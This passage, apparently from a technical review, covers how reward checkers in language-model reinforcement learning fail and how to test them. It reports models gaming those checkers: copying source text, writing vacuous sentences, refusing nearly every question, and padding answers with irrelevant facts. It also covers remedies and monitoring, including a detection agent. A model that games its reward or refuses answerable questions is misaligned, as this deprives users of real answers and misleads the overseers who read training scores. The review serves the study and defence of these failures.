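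The same factor, 1 − FN − FP, is the average difference in reward between a good output and a bad one. The constant FP cancels within a GRPO group, so the sign of the factor determines the direction of learning. When it is positive, training favors good outputs on average. At zero, the check rewards good and bad outputs equally often, and below zero it rewards bad outputs more often. Gupta and Joshi report code generation experiments consistent with this account.

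A single update can still reinforce a bad output. If all eight rollouts in a group are bad, a check with a 5% false-positive rate passes at least one of them about a third of the time, and any rollout that passes gets a large advantage. But random errors reinforce different outputs each time, so their effects mostly cancel over many groups.

Policies can learn despite a surprising amount of this noise. In one study in the synthesis, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of its training questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% were reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning in that case. Random errors can also lower final accuracy when the number of training steps is fixed or a KL penalty limits how far the policy can move, so the formula describes a fairly favorable case.

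The share of rewards that go to bad outputs also depends on *q*. On a hard prompt where only 2% of outputs are good, the example check correctly passes 1.8% of all outputs and wrongly passes 4.9%, so nearly three quarters of the passes are mistakes. When the policy rarely makes errors, most of the check's mistakes are good outputs that it fails. *HALLMARK* estimates that if 2% of references are invented, even the best independent checkers flag 6 to 10 references for each invented one they catch. A policy that seldom invents references would then receive most of its penalties for genuine ones.

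### Errors the policy can learn to produce

A systematic error depends on some feature of the output, such as its style, and the policy can learn to produce that feature more often. Suppose the check fails 10% of good outputs as before, but passes every bad output in one style and fails all other bad outputs. At first, 5% of bad outputs have the style, so when *q* is 0.2 the observed pass rate is 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22, the same as with random errors. If the policy learns to use the style in every output, the pass rate rises to 0.18 + 0.80 = 0.98 while *q* stays at 0.2.

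With random errors at the measured rates, the pass rate could not exceed 0.90 even if every output were good, because the check would fail 10% of them. A higher pass rate during training is therefore a sign that the error rates have changed, and a reason to label a new sample.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic checker errors by adding them to an exact checker for decimal arithmetic and training two small models against it. Random errors mostly delayed learning, and so did most systematic false negatives, since the models learned to avoid whatever the checker wrongly rejected. Systematic false positives did more harm. When the checker accepted answers close to the right one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and accuracy stalled.

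In a later experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers on only one side of the right answer, which halved the range of wrong answers it accepted. This lowered the initial false-positive rate but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the policy to guess consistently too high or too low. An average error rate measured before training wouldn't have predicted this.

Two other measurements were more informative: how often the starting policy produced the pattern that the checker wrongly accepted, and whether outputs with that pattern were better or worse than average. Common patterns tended to cause collapse if they appeared mostly in bad outputs, and to stop progress early if they appeared mostly in good ones. Rare patterns in bad outputs usually faded away. These are only tendencies, because each pattern had just one training run.

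For each bad pattern, Lyu and colleagues multiplied the judge's false-positive rate by how often the starting policy produced the pattern, and predicted that the policy would first exploit the one with the highest product. This prediction was correct in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, while predictions from the false-positive rate alone were correct in 6. Measuring how often the policy produced each pattern took 4,000 samples, about 5% of the outputs in one training run.

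A check that wrongly passes none of 300 bad outputs in a test could still have a false-positive rate of 1%, so the test can't rule out this kind of failure. With 256 rollouts per step, 80% of them bad, that rate would allow about two wrong passes per step, or about 600 in 300 steps. If they all shared one pattern, they would have been enough for some of the flaws in Lyu and colleagues' main runs to take hold.

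False negatives also need to be counted separately for each kind of question, because they can cluster on one kind, as they did with Yue and Vance's strict judge.

### Testing on outputs that come later

Because training changes the policy, a sample from the starting policy represents its outputs only during the first steps of training. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that had no reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest. These measurements come from fixed models, and Gupta and Joshi caution that few studies have measured such changes during training.

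The test sample should therefore include outputs from stronger models and answers to harder prompts. It should also include the highest-scoring of many rollouts for the same prompt, because selecting outputs by score is a mild version of what training does. A short pilot run can add outputs from a policy that has already begun to adapt to the check. These sources can't fully reproduce the outputs of a policy after thousands of steps, but together they cover much more than a random sample from the starting policy.

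The check's own behavior can also change. In *HALLMARK*'s tests, GPT-5.1 rejected 41% of genuine references in the main set, mostly papers from 2021 to 2023, and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025. Many of the newer papers appeared after the model's training data ended. Rewording the prompt changed the same model's rejection rate by 10 to 37 percentage points but hardly changed the ranking of the models. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 7.2% of genuine references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September under the same model name. A developer should test the exact prompt and model version that will run in training, and repeat the test if a provider hosts the model.

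### Altering answers that are known to be good

Labeling takes time, so it helps to generate some test cases automatically. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for testing the verifier of a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks on a simulated phone. Each task has a known correct sequence of actions, such as sending an email or changing a calendar entry. The verifier compares the agent's actions with this sequence, using exact matching for details such as identifiers and a judge for free text.

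To test the verifier, they alter the known-good sequence in ways that should either leave it valid or make it invalid, then see whether the verdict is right. The same method works for citation checks. Suppose a correct answer about the Tay Bridge cites a passage that gives the date of the collapse but doesn't mention a train:

| Change to the answer | Right verdict |
|---|---|
| "28 December 1879" becomes "December 28, 1879" | Pass |
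| "Collapsed" becomes "fell down" | Pass |
| The fields appear in a different order | Pass |
| The year of the collapse becomes 1878 | Fail |
| The citation points to a passage about another bridge | Fail |
| The answer adds that everyone on the train died | Fail |

Each case changes one thing, so a wrong verdict shows which kind of error the check misses. *HALLMARK* includes many references built this way. Most of the models it tested easily caught the crudest fabrications, but almost all had trouble when a reference listed another paper's authors or got only a word or two of the title wrong.

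An alteration doesn't always have the intended effect, so someone should inspect a sample. An audit of *HALLMARK*'s labels reclassified 27 entries in its main development set as real papers. Without the audit, a checker that correctly accepted them would have been scored as giving false positives.

Froger and colleagues point out that these tests catch only the errors their designers expect, and that altered solutions may not resemble what agents actually do. So they also hand-labeled 450 action sequences from agents running on various models. In the table, precision is the share of passed sequences that were successful, and recall is the share of successful sequences that passed.

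| Verifier | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge given all the criteria at once | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| The full verifier, with Llama 3.3 70B as its judge | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| The full verifier, with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 96% | 98% | 89% |

Together, the figures in the first row imply that about a third of the sequences were successful and that the simple judge passed roughly a third of the failures. The last row shows why a check needs a new test when its model is replaced. The false-negative rate rose from 5% to 11%, perhaps because the researchers had adjusted the prompts for Llama. Testing also has limits, since an agent trained against an early version of this verifier still found a way to exploit it.

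### Training against checks with known faults

Researchers can measure how much harm a faulty check does only if they know the true reward for every rollout, and normally they don't. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can compute the true reward. A model sees a set of access rules and a decision to allow or block a request, and explains the decision by naming the features of the request that caused it, such as the user's role. Requests have ten features and 124,416 possible combinations of them, so the program can try every combination and find exactly which features determine each decision. The true reward is mainly an F1 score for the features the model names, so naming irrelevant ones lowers it, much as useless citations should lower a citation score.

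The researchers built seven kinds of faulty check. For example, the sufficiency check tests only whether the named features are enough to settle the decision, so an explanation that names all ten always passes. Before training, they ran the checks on prepared explanations of known quality, including accurate, incomplete and padded ones. They measured each check's selection error, which is how often it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. They also recorded whether the check's scores were too high on average (over-lenient) or too low (over-strict).

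They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each check for 150 steps. The true reward was 0.731 before training. Two numbers in the last column are from two runs.

| Check used in training | Selection error | Bias | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 21% | Lenient | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only, no cost for extra features | 19% | Lenient | 0.692 |
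| Decision only, reasons ignored | 45% | Lenient | 0.714 |
| Similar features treated as one | 4% | Lenient | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Each feature misread with 5% probability | 8% | Strict | 0.821 |
| Each feature misread with 15% probability | 19% | Strict | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Each feature misread with 30% probability | 35% | Strict | 0.641 |
| One access rule missing | 7% | Strict | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model reads the explanation | 9% | Strict | 0.865 |

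Checks that put explanations in nearly the right order did little harm, even when their scores were too high or too low. The check that ignored reasons soon gave every rollout the same score, so the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

Arunkumar and colleagues defined damage as the loss of true reward compared with training on the exact check. They plotted it against the selection error multiplied by the share of steps in which the rollouts' scores differed. Damage rose 2.3 times as steeply for over-lenient checks as for over-strict ones (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3). When they repeated the experiment with different software and an additional model, the ratio was 3.2, but the interval was wider (1.0 to 10.5).

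This doesn't mean lenient checks did 2.3 times as much harm in total. The sufficiency check and the check with 15% misreading had similar selection errors, and both lowered the policy's true reward by about 0.2. The sufficiency check did so in fewer steps, because all the rollouts had the same score in 34% to 45% of steps. Fitting the published data points to selection error alone gives slopes of about 0.60 for lenient checks and 0.76 for strict ones, which reverses the difference. Four of the seven runs with strict checks also used random misreading, so the comparison is partly between systematic and random errors.

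Lenient checks are worrying mainly because their damage is hard to see. In one run, the sufficiency check's average score on new examples reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. By contrast, the checks that misread features gave scores below the true reward. The sufficiency check also did damage in all ten repeat runs, though the loss was only 0.017 to 0.096. None of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the difference.

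They recommend a strict check over a lenient one if a developer has to choose. This seems sensible when the policy could learn to produce outputs that a lenient check wrongly passes, but the evidence on random errors is mixed. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on code in which false positives did slightly more harm than false negatives, while Arunkumar and colleagues cite one on school mathematics in which false negatives did more harm.

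### An order for the tests

The cheapest tests come first, so that the developer can repair obvious faults before paying for labels.

1. **Fix the version.** Record the check's code, prompt, model and threshold. Any later change means repeating the tests.
2. **Run the altered answers.** Start with known-good answers, change one thing at a time, and include changes that should pass.
3. **Label real outputs.** Take one rollout per prompt from the starting policy and from stronger models, and have people label them without seeing the check's verdict. Aim for at least 300 outputs that should pass and 300 that should fail.
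4. **Report both error rates.** Give each with an interval, and break them down by type of claim, type of source and difficulty.
5. **Test the ranking.** Pair better answers with worse ones, including padded and incomplete versions, and count how often the full reward prefers the worse answer.
6. **Read the highest-scoring outputs.** Look for any feature shared by the ones that should have failed. Then measure how often the check passes such outputs and how often the policy produces them.
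7. **Run a short pilot.** Label a new sample from its last steps, compare the error rates with those from step 3, and count the groups in which every rollout gets the same score.
8. **Keep a fixed test set.** Set aside some labeled cases to rerun during training, and decide in advance what change in the error rates will stop the run.

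## How models in training exploit the checks, and the remedies

A check that makes no mistakes can still give a policy the wrong incentive. When a reward measures the share of an answer's sentences that the sources support, the policy can raise it by copying more from them, without getting better at writing supported sentences of its own. The copied sentences are supported, so counting the checker's errors before training wouldn't reveal the problem.

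Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, measured how far training pushes models in this direction. Their policies answered questions from a few retrieved passages, in prose without citation markers. The reward was the share of sentences in an answer that the checker Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B judged the passages to support.

### Why copying raises the reward

They call a sentence copied if at least half of its words fall inside runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages. All other sentences are authored. The reward for an answer is then

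$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

where *ρ* is the share of the answer's sentences that are copied, *s_c* is the share of copied sentences that the checker passes, and *s_a* is the share of authored sentences that it passes. The formula is a weighted average of the two pass rates, rearranged to show the effect of *ρ*. If copied sentences pass more often than authored ones, *R* rises with every sentence that the policy copies instead of writing.

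Before training, the checker rejected 15.3% of Qwen3.5-9B's authored sentences on ASQA and 4.2% of its copied ones, so *s_a* was 0.847 and *s_c* was 0.958. At those rates, an answer with one copied sentence out of five has an expected reward of 0.847 + 0.2 × 0.111 = 0.869. With four copied sentences, the expected reward rises to 0.936, although the remaining authored sentence is as likely to be wrong as before.

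Copied sentences do contain fewer errors than authored ones. In RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people marked the errors, 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of authored ones contained an error. Checkers are also more likely to pass sentences that merely stay close to the source. Among authored sentences, the reward's checker passed 74.8% of the third that was least similar to the passages and 91.4% of the third that was most similar. Part of that gap may also reflect a real difference in accuracy, since a writer who stays close to a source has fewer chances to distort it.

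### What training did with the incentive

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways. In the table, copy share is the share of an answer's words that fall inside the matching runs. A vacuous sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match is the share of the expected short answers that appear in the text.

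| Training, tested on ASQA | Reward | Copy share | Words | Vacuous | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Plain GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with a copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| Preference pairs | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

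Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum while the answers got much worse. By the end, 81% of them contained no sentence the model had written itself. Copying can't explain the whole rise, because copying every sentence at the original pass rate would give a reward of only 95.8. The policy must also have dropped the sentences most likely to fail.

The KL penalty grows as the policy drifts from the original model. In theory, the best policy under a penalty of strength β multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(*R*/β) and rescales the results. Pham and colleagues set β to 0.04, so if one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by about 12. With β at 0.4, the factor would be 1.3. A stronger penalty makes the policy move less, but still towards whatever raises *R*. In the experiment, copying stayed at its original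 level under the penalty, but answers became shorter and refusals more than doubled. The original model already refused some questions, so refusing more often probably added little to the penalty.

The copy penalty subtracted a multiple of the copy share, just large enough to cancel the average advantage of copying. With this penalty, the policy copied much less and refused to answer nearly two thirds of the questions. A refusal such as "The passages do not contain the answer" copies nothing, and the checker must have passed most of these refusals, because the reward reached 92.0. Across all the models and test sets, 47.2% of the refusals under this penalty were for questions that the passages answered at least partly.

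The last row comes from training on pairs of answers sampled before training began, with the higher-reward answer preferred. Copying rose here too, and it still rose, to 44.9%, when the two answers in every pair copied almost equally. This is probably because the preferred answers stayed closer to the passages in other ways.

The shortcut depends on the policy. Under plain GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B settled on sentences such as "A film was made" and "A song was released". Its reward reached 99.8 while its exact match fell to 0.5. Its copy share dropped from 45.5% to 4.6%, so a developer who watched only for copying would have thought training was going well.

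GRPO contributes to the problem by giving every token in an answer the same advantage. Suppose one answer has three supported sentences, one of them copied, and another has two supported authored sentences and an unsupported one. The first gets a reward of 1 and the second gets 2/3, so the update reinforces the copied sentence and discourages the two good sentences in the second answer. In samples from the untrained models, excluding answers with an advantage of zero, GRPO would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied sentences and 75.5% of the good authored ones.

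### Authored-Sentence Credit

Pham and colleagues propose a remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), that scores sentences instead of answers. For each question, the policy samples eight answers, and a program processes every sentence as follows.

1. **Copy test.** A copied sentence gets a credit of 0, even if the passages support it.
2. **Vacuity test.** The checker reads the sentence with the question in place of the passages. If the sentence passes, its credit is 0, because it needed no evidence.
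3. **Support test.** The checker compares each remaining sentence with the passages and returns a probability *p* of support. The credit is 0 if *p* is 0.5 or less, and 1 − ln *p* / ln 0.5 otherwise. A probability of 0.7 earns 0.49, and 0.9 earns 0.85.
4. **Comparison.** The program subtracts the average credit of all the sentences in the eight answers and divides by the standard deviation. Every token in a sentence receives the resulting advantage.

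As an example with two answers, suppose the question is "When did the first Tay Bridge fall, and why?" and the passage reads "The first Tay Bridge opened in June 1878 and collapsed in a storm on 28 December 1879."

| Answer | Sentence | Verdict | Credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The first Tay Bridge opened in June 1878 and collapsed in a storm on 28 December 1879. | Copied | 0 | −0.5 |
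| A | The bridge fell. | Vacuous | 0 | −0.5 |
| A | It had stood for about eighteen months when a winter storm destroyed it. | Supported, *p* = 0.9 | 0.85 | +1.5 |
| B | Its iron columns were badly cast. | Unsupported | 0 | −0.5 |

Under the ordinary reward, answer A would earn 1 and answer B would earn 0, so GRPO would reinforce all three sentences of A. With ASC, it reinforces only the third. A sentence that fails a test always has the lowest advantage in its group, and that advantage is negative whenever any other sentence earns credit.

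Pham and colleagues trained four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five sets of questions, three of which were not used in training. Across these 20 combinations, the error rate of authored sentences (the share that the passages don't support) fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported authored sentences per answer rose by a median of 46%. Two models not used in training judged whether the passages supported each sentence. The table gives averages over the five sets for Qwen3.5-9B. The "sentence reward" also compares sentences with sentences, but it has no copy or vacuity test and gives full credit to any sentence above the threshold.

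| Training | Error rate of authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GRPO with a copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 0.2% |

The copy penalty has the lowest error rate because the policy hardly answers anything. The sentence reward is a stronger alternative to ASC, with a lower average error rate on the other three models. Pham and colleagues discount many of those results because the sentence reward increased copying by more than 3 points, their limit for calling a change a shortcut. ASC has the lowest error rate in 18 of the 20 combinations under that limit, but would have the lowest in 8 if the limit were 10 points. Stronger evidence for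 ASC is that it produced more supported content on every model without increasing copying or refusals.

Each test contributed to the result. When the researchers removed the copy test, Qwen3.5-9B's average copy share rose to 33.3%. When they removed the vacuity test, the model's error rate on ExpertQA, a set of questions from specialists, rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

Two people also labeled sentences without knowing which model had written them. On 250 questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, they found 33.2% of the original model's authored sentences unsupported, compared with 24.8% after ASC, a relative fall of about a quarter. The automatic judge's labels showed a 38% fall for the same model and questions, so the headline figure may somewhat overstate the improvement. When the annotators compared whole answers, they preferred ASC's in 22 of 75 pairs and the original model's in 12, a difference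 that could be due to chance. Two language-model judges rated the answers about equal.

ASC errs in the opposite direction from the penalties. It gives no credit for declining, so the trained models tried to answer questions that the passages didn't cover. The judge preferred the original model's refusal in most such cases, and ASC won only 32.3% of 181 comparisons (counting ties as half). The copy test also checks only for matching words, so it counts a close paraphrase as authored. The trained models didn't exploit this much, since ASC produced fewer near-copies than the original model in 17 of the 20 combinations, but larger models or models trained for longer might. Some tools should quote their sources, because a copied sentence may be the best answer for a reader who wants the exact wording of a statute.

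### Other shortcuts, by the check they satisfy

| Check | Shortcut | Change to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Support | A few safe claims | Add credit for detail |
| Support, with credit for detail | True facts that don't answer the question | Add a judge's view of the whole answer |
| Support | Trivial statements | Give no credit for what the question alone supports |
| Citation precision | No citations | Score uncited factual claims as 0 |
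| Citation resolution and support | Sources that played no part in the answer | Alter the evidence and see whether the output changes |
| Any check that refusals pass or avoid | Refusing to answer | Set the reward for refusing by the difficulty of the question |
| Structure or final label | Placeholders, or a bare answer | Score the content as well |

If the reward measured only citation precision, a report with no citations would get the maximum score, so *DR Tulu* and Zhu and colleagues combine precision with recall.

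Citing sources without using them is harder to prevent. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes a reward for research agents based on corrupting the cited evidence and measuring the agent's confidence that the evidence is helpful. If the agent relies on the content, its confidence should fall. An agent that answers without calling any tool gets no citation reward.

A model can learn to refuse nearly every question even when refusing earns almost no reward. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for declining. When they set that amount to 0.05 and trained without first fine-tuning on examples, the agent declined 99.9% of questions. This is probably largely because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives a single refusal among seven wrong answers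 the same large advantage whether its reward is 0.05 or 0.5.

To remedy this, they estimate the policy's chance *p* of answering each question correctly before this training starts, and set the basic reward for declining at 1 − *p*^γ. With γ at 0.2, the reward for declining is 0.13 when *p* = 0.5, so trying to answer has the higher expected reward. When *p* = 0.05, the reward for declining is 0.45, which makes declining the better option. The two options are equal when *p* is about 0.25. They then lower the reward for declining if the policy declines more often than expected across a batch, and raise it if the policy declines too rarely. In runs that began with fine-tuning, the share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. This kind of reward could complement ASC, which gives no credit for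 a justified refusal.

When a reward checks only the final label, the model's explanations can shrink. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations fell from about 250 words to fewer than 50 when only the true-or-false verdict counted. The placeholder text that policies write in required fields is a more extreme case of the same problem.

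Adding a reward to fix one shortcut can create another. Programs that check whether an answer follows instructions, such as a word limit, don't check whether it is a sensible reply. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested a bonus for answers to which the original model gave a high probability as replies. Repetitive text is very predictable, so the model in training produced more of it. Average answer length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and rated quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

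### Precision, detail and relevance

A single correct fact has perfect precision and is much easier to write than fifty. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to balance precision against detail when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer factual questions. Their checker extracts the claims from an answer and searches the web for evidence. With *F* supported claims out of *T*, the reward is

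$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{better than the original model's answer}]$$

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator. One correct claim out of one earns 0.5, three out of three earn 0.75, and 30 out of 40 earn 0.73, so the added 1 discourages only very short answers. The second term rewards detail on a logarithmic scale, so each extra fact adds less than the last. The third term is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model.

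They trained the model with different parts of this reward and tested it on six sets of questions. Win rate is how often a separate judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
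| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When rewarded only for precision and detail, the policy achieved the highest precision in the table and made many more supported claims, but GPT-4o judged its answers the worst. The policy had learned to add true statements that didn't answer the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment replied that he was an immigration attorney, then offered general information instead, giving many correct facts about immigration law.

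The relevance term stopped most of this, but a large enough reward for detail brought it back, as the last row shows. The developer has to choose a trade-off when setting the weight on detail. At λ = 0.01, the full reward gave 13% more supported claims than precision and relevance alone, but precision fell by one point and win rate by 2.6 points.

Chen and colleagues used different models in training and in the final evaluation, both for checking claims and for comparing answers. This makes it less likely that the policy merely learned the quirks of one checker. But they had no human ratings, so the win rates depend on GPT-4o's judgments.

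*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding coverage without precision produced longer answers with more unnecessary or incorrect content.

### Finding exploitation in the rollouts

Developers rarely know when exploitation began, which makes it hard to test methods of detecting it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a testbed that creates exploitation on purpose. One judge scores each answer normally. A second checks for a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise of the answer, and adds 0.5 to the reward if the feature is present. The researchers can track the normal score and the bonus separately.

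They define the onset of exploitation as the first step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers containing the feature both pass their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. Exploitation appeared in six of eight runs with Qwen3-4B, starting between steps 68 and 478. It appeared earlier when the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones at the start of training, probably because training on real quality then reinforced the feature too.

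The researchers also built a detection agent, a language model that reads the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a possible shortcut, writes code to count it, and narrows down the step when it began to spread. In the six runs with exploitation, the best version's estimate of the onset was off by 20 steps on average, although most of that error came from one run, where it was 82 steps late. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed exploitation in three of the six runs, and showing one of them the score didn't help. A fluent answer full of self-praise may look harmless unless it is compared with answers from 300 steps earlier.

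These results come from one small policy and one planted bias per run. Every run in the comparison contained exploitation, so the comparison can't be used to estimate the rate of false alarms. The agent could also look at answers from late in the run, when the shortcut was already widespread, which a developer watching a live run can't do.

### What to monitor

A developer can catch many of these shortcuts by taking a few measurements on a fixed set of prompts before training and at intervals during it. The intervals should be short at first. In Pham and colleagues' plain GRPO run, answers had already shrunk within the first quarter of training, and copy share had passed 70% by the midpoint.

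Their definition of a shortcut makes a reasonable alarm. It is met when copy share or refusals rise more than 3 points above the original model's, or when answers fall below 85% of the original model's length. The alarm is reliable only with enough prompts. With 300 prompts and a refusal rate near 5%, the difference between two independent measurements has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so chance alone will sometimes trigger the alarm. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 1 point.

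**Answer length** needs both a minimum and a maximum, since a policy can drop risky claims or add padding. Counting supported claims also helps, because a longer answer may contain no more information.

Refusals should be counted separately for questions that the sources answer and questions that they don't. The overall refusal rate can fall for a bad reason, as it did when ASC's policies stopped declining questions that their passages couldn't answer.

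**Copy share** requires only a word-matching program to measure. A low value doesn't prove that the writing is good, as Llama's "A song was released" shows, so the developer should also run the vacuity test on a sample.

**Citations per answer** can fall because the policy avoids the citation check, or rise because the judge favors answers with many references, as the preference model in Naboulsi's study did. Counting distinct sources and uncited factual claims helps distinguish useful citations from padding.

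**A second checker** that plays no part in training can reveal that the policy has learned the first one's mistakes, but its pass rate can also mislead. Under a checker that Pham and colleagues kept out of training, the share of authored sentences with support rose from 82.5% to 96.1% during the plain GRPO run, because the few sentences the policy still wrote were very safe. The number of supported authored sentences per answer is harder to inflate this way, since it falls when the policy stops writing. People should still label a sample occasionally, because both checkers can give higher scores to text that stays close to its source.

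## What the checks can and cannot measure in open-ended tasks

A program can check a citation against an index and a record against a schema, but it has no comparable reference for checking whether a research report is complete. The main attempt to fill this gap is a rubric whose criteria come from retrieved evidence. The judge then checks whether the report contains certain facts found by a search, instead of deciding whether it covers the subject well.

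### Writing criteria from search results

The reward in *DR Tulu* gives each criterion *k* a weight *wₖ*, which is negative for faults. A judge scores how well the answer meets each criterion, and the total is

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, J_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

where *Jₖ* is 0, 0.5 or 1. How much this tests depends on the wording. An answer can satisfy "explains why the Tay Bridge fell" with an invented cause, but it can satisfy "states that the bridge collapsed in a storm" only by giving the right one. To write the second criterion, a model has to know the answer.

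For just over half of its training questions, *DR Tulu* therefore runs a web search and gives the results to the model that writes the criteria. These criteria stay in use for the whole run. The other questions come from a dataset that already has rubrics. At each training step, the model that writes the criteria reads the new rollouts, including what they retrieved, and adds more criteria. Some of these reward useful facts found in a rollout, and others penalize bad behavior such as copying. A program then discards any added criterion on which all the rollouts score the same and keeps the ones whose scores vary most.

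A language model with web access judged how many criteria stated a specific fact and whether those facts were right:

| How the model wrote the criteria | State a specific fact | Accuracy of those facts |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 22% | 0.94 |
| From search results | 56% | 0.97 |
| From rollouts during training | 52% | 1.00 |

The accuracy scores are a little generous, because facts that the grader couldn't verify didn't lower them.

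More specific criteria led to only slightly better training. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, *DR Tulu* compared 500 steps of training with three fixed sets of criteria:

| Criteria | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| One general prompt for all questions | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
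| Written from memory | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Written from search results | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

Training with search-based criteria gave the best average score, but almost all of the gain over no training came from SQAv2, the benchmark that depends most on citations. These runs trained only on questions about scientific literature, which may explain why the other scores fell or barely changed. Longer training on more varied questions raised all four scores.

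In a separate comparison, removing the evolving criteria lowered scores by up to two points. Their main advantage is that they can respond to unexpected behavior. When the researchers trained a model on a single request for a survey paper, some rollouts contained Python code. The evolving rubric gained a criterion against irrelevant code, and the code became less common.

### Starting from the evidence

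A question doesn't show what evidence exists, so one search may miss much of what a good report should contain. DeepRubric, by Zhu and colleagues, instead collects the evidence first and then writes a question to fit it.

A language model starts with a topic, such as the Tay Bridge disaster. It splits the topic into narrower questions, perhaps about the cause, the deaths and the inquiry, and retrieves documents for each. It keeps splitting, up to three levels deep, until it finds no further question that the documents can answer. The resulting evidence tree has about 55 questions on average. The model then works back up from the narrowest questions and writes one research question together with its criteria. GPT-5.1 checks each pair. It revised 91.5% of them, dropped 7.9% and left 0.6% unchanged.

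Rubrics have seven criteria on average. About 58% of the criteria are factual and have supporting documents. The others are logical, such as a requirement to compare two explanations, and have no supporting documents.

To test the criteria alone, Zhu and colleagues kept the training questions fixed and changed how the model wrote the rubrics. After 75 steps, the averages over three benchmarks were:

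| Criteria | Average |
|---|---|
| From the evidence tree | 67.1 |
| From the evidence tree, without revision | 65.6 |
| Written from memory | 64.8 |
| Written from search results | 63.3 |

The last two rows reverse the result in *DR Tulu*, where search-based criteria beat those written from memory by 1.1 points. Both gaps are small enough that chance could explain them. The test also favors the tree because each question was written to match its own tree, and real users' questions don't come with a tree.

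The full DeepRubric run averaged 68.3 after 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues compare this with an intermediate checkpoint of *DR Tulu*, which averaged 68.2 after 9,700 GPU-hours. The finished DR Tulu model averages 69.8 on the same benchmarks, after about 27,000 GPU-hours. DeepRubric still used far fewer GPU-hours, although the hours aren't strictly comparable because the GPUs and search tools differed.

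Zhu and colleagues also tested the rubrics directly by changing three to five facts, such as a name or a date, in each of 750 reports and having a judge score both versions. With the tree's criteria, the judge failed to score the original higher in 46 cases, compared with 99 for search-based criteria. The reports came from the model trained on tree-based criteria, so they probably contained many of the facts those criteria check for, which would favor the tree. The test only altered facts that were present, so it doesn't show whether the rubrics would detect a missing one.

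### When the judge is wrong

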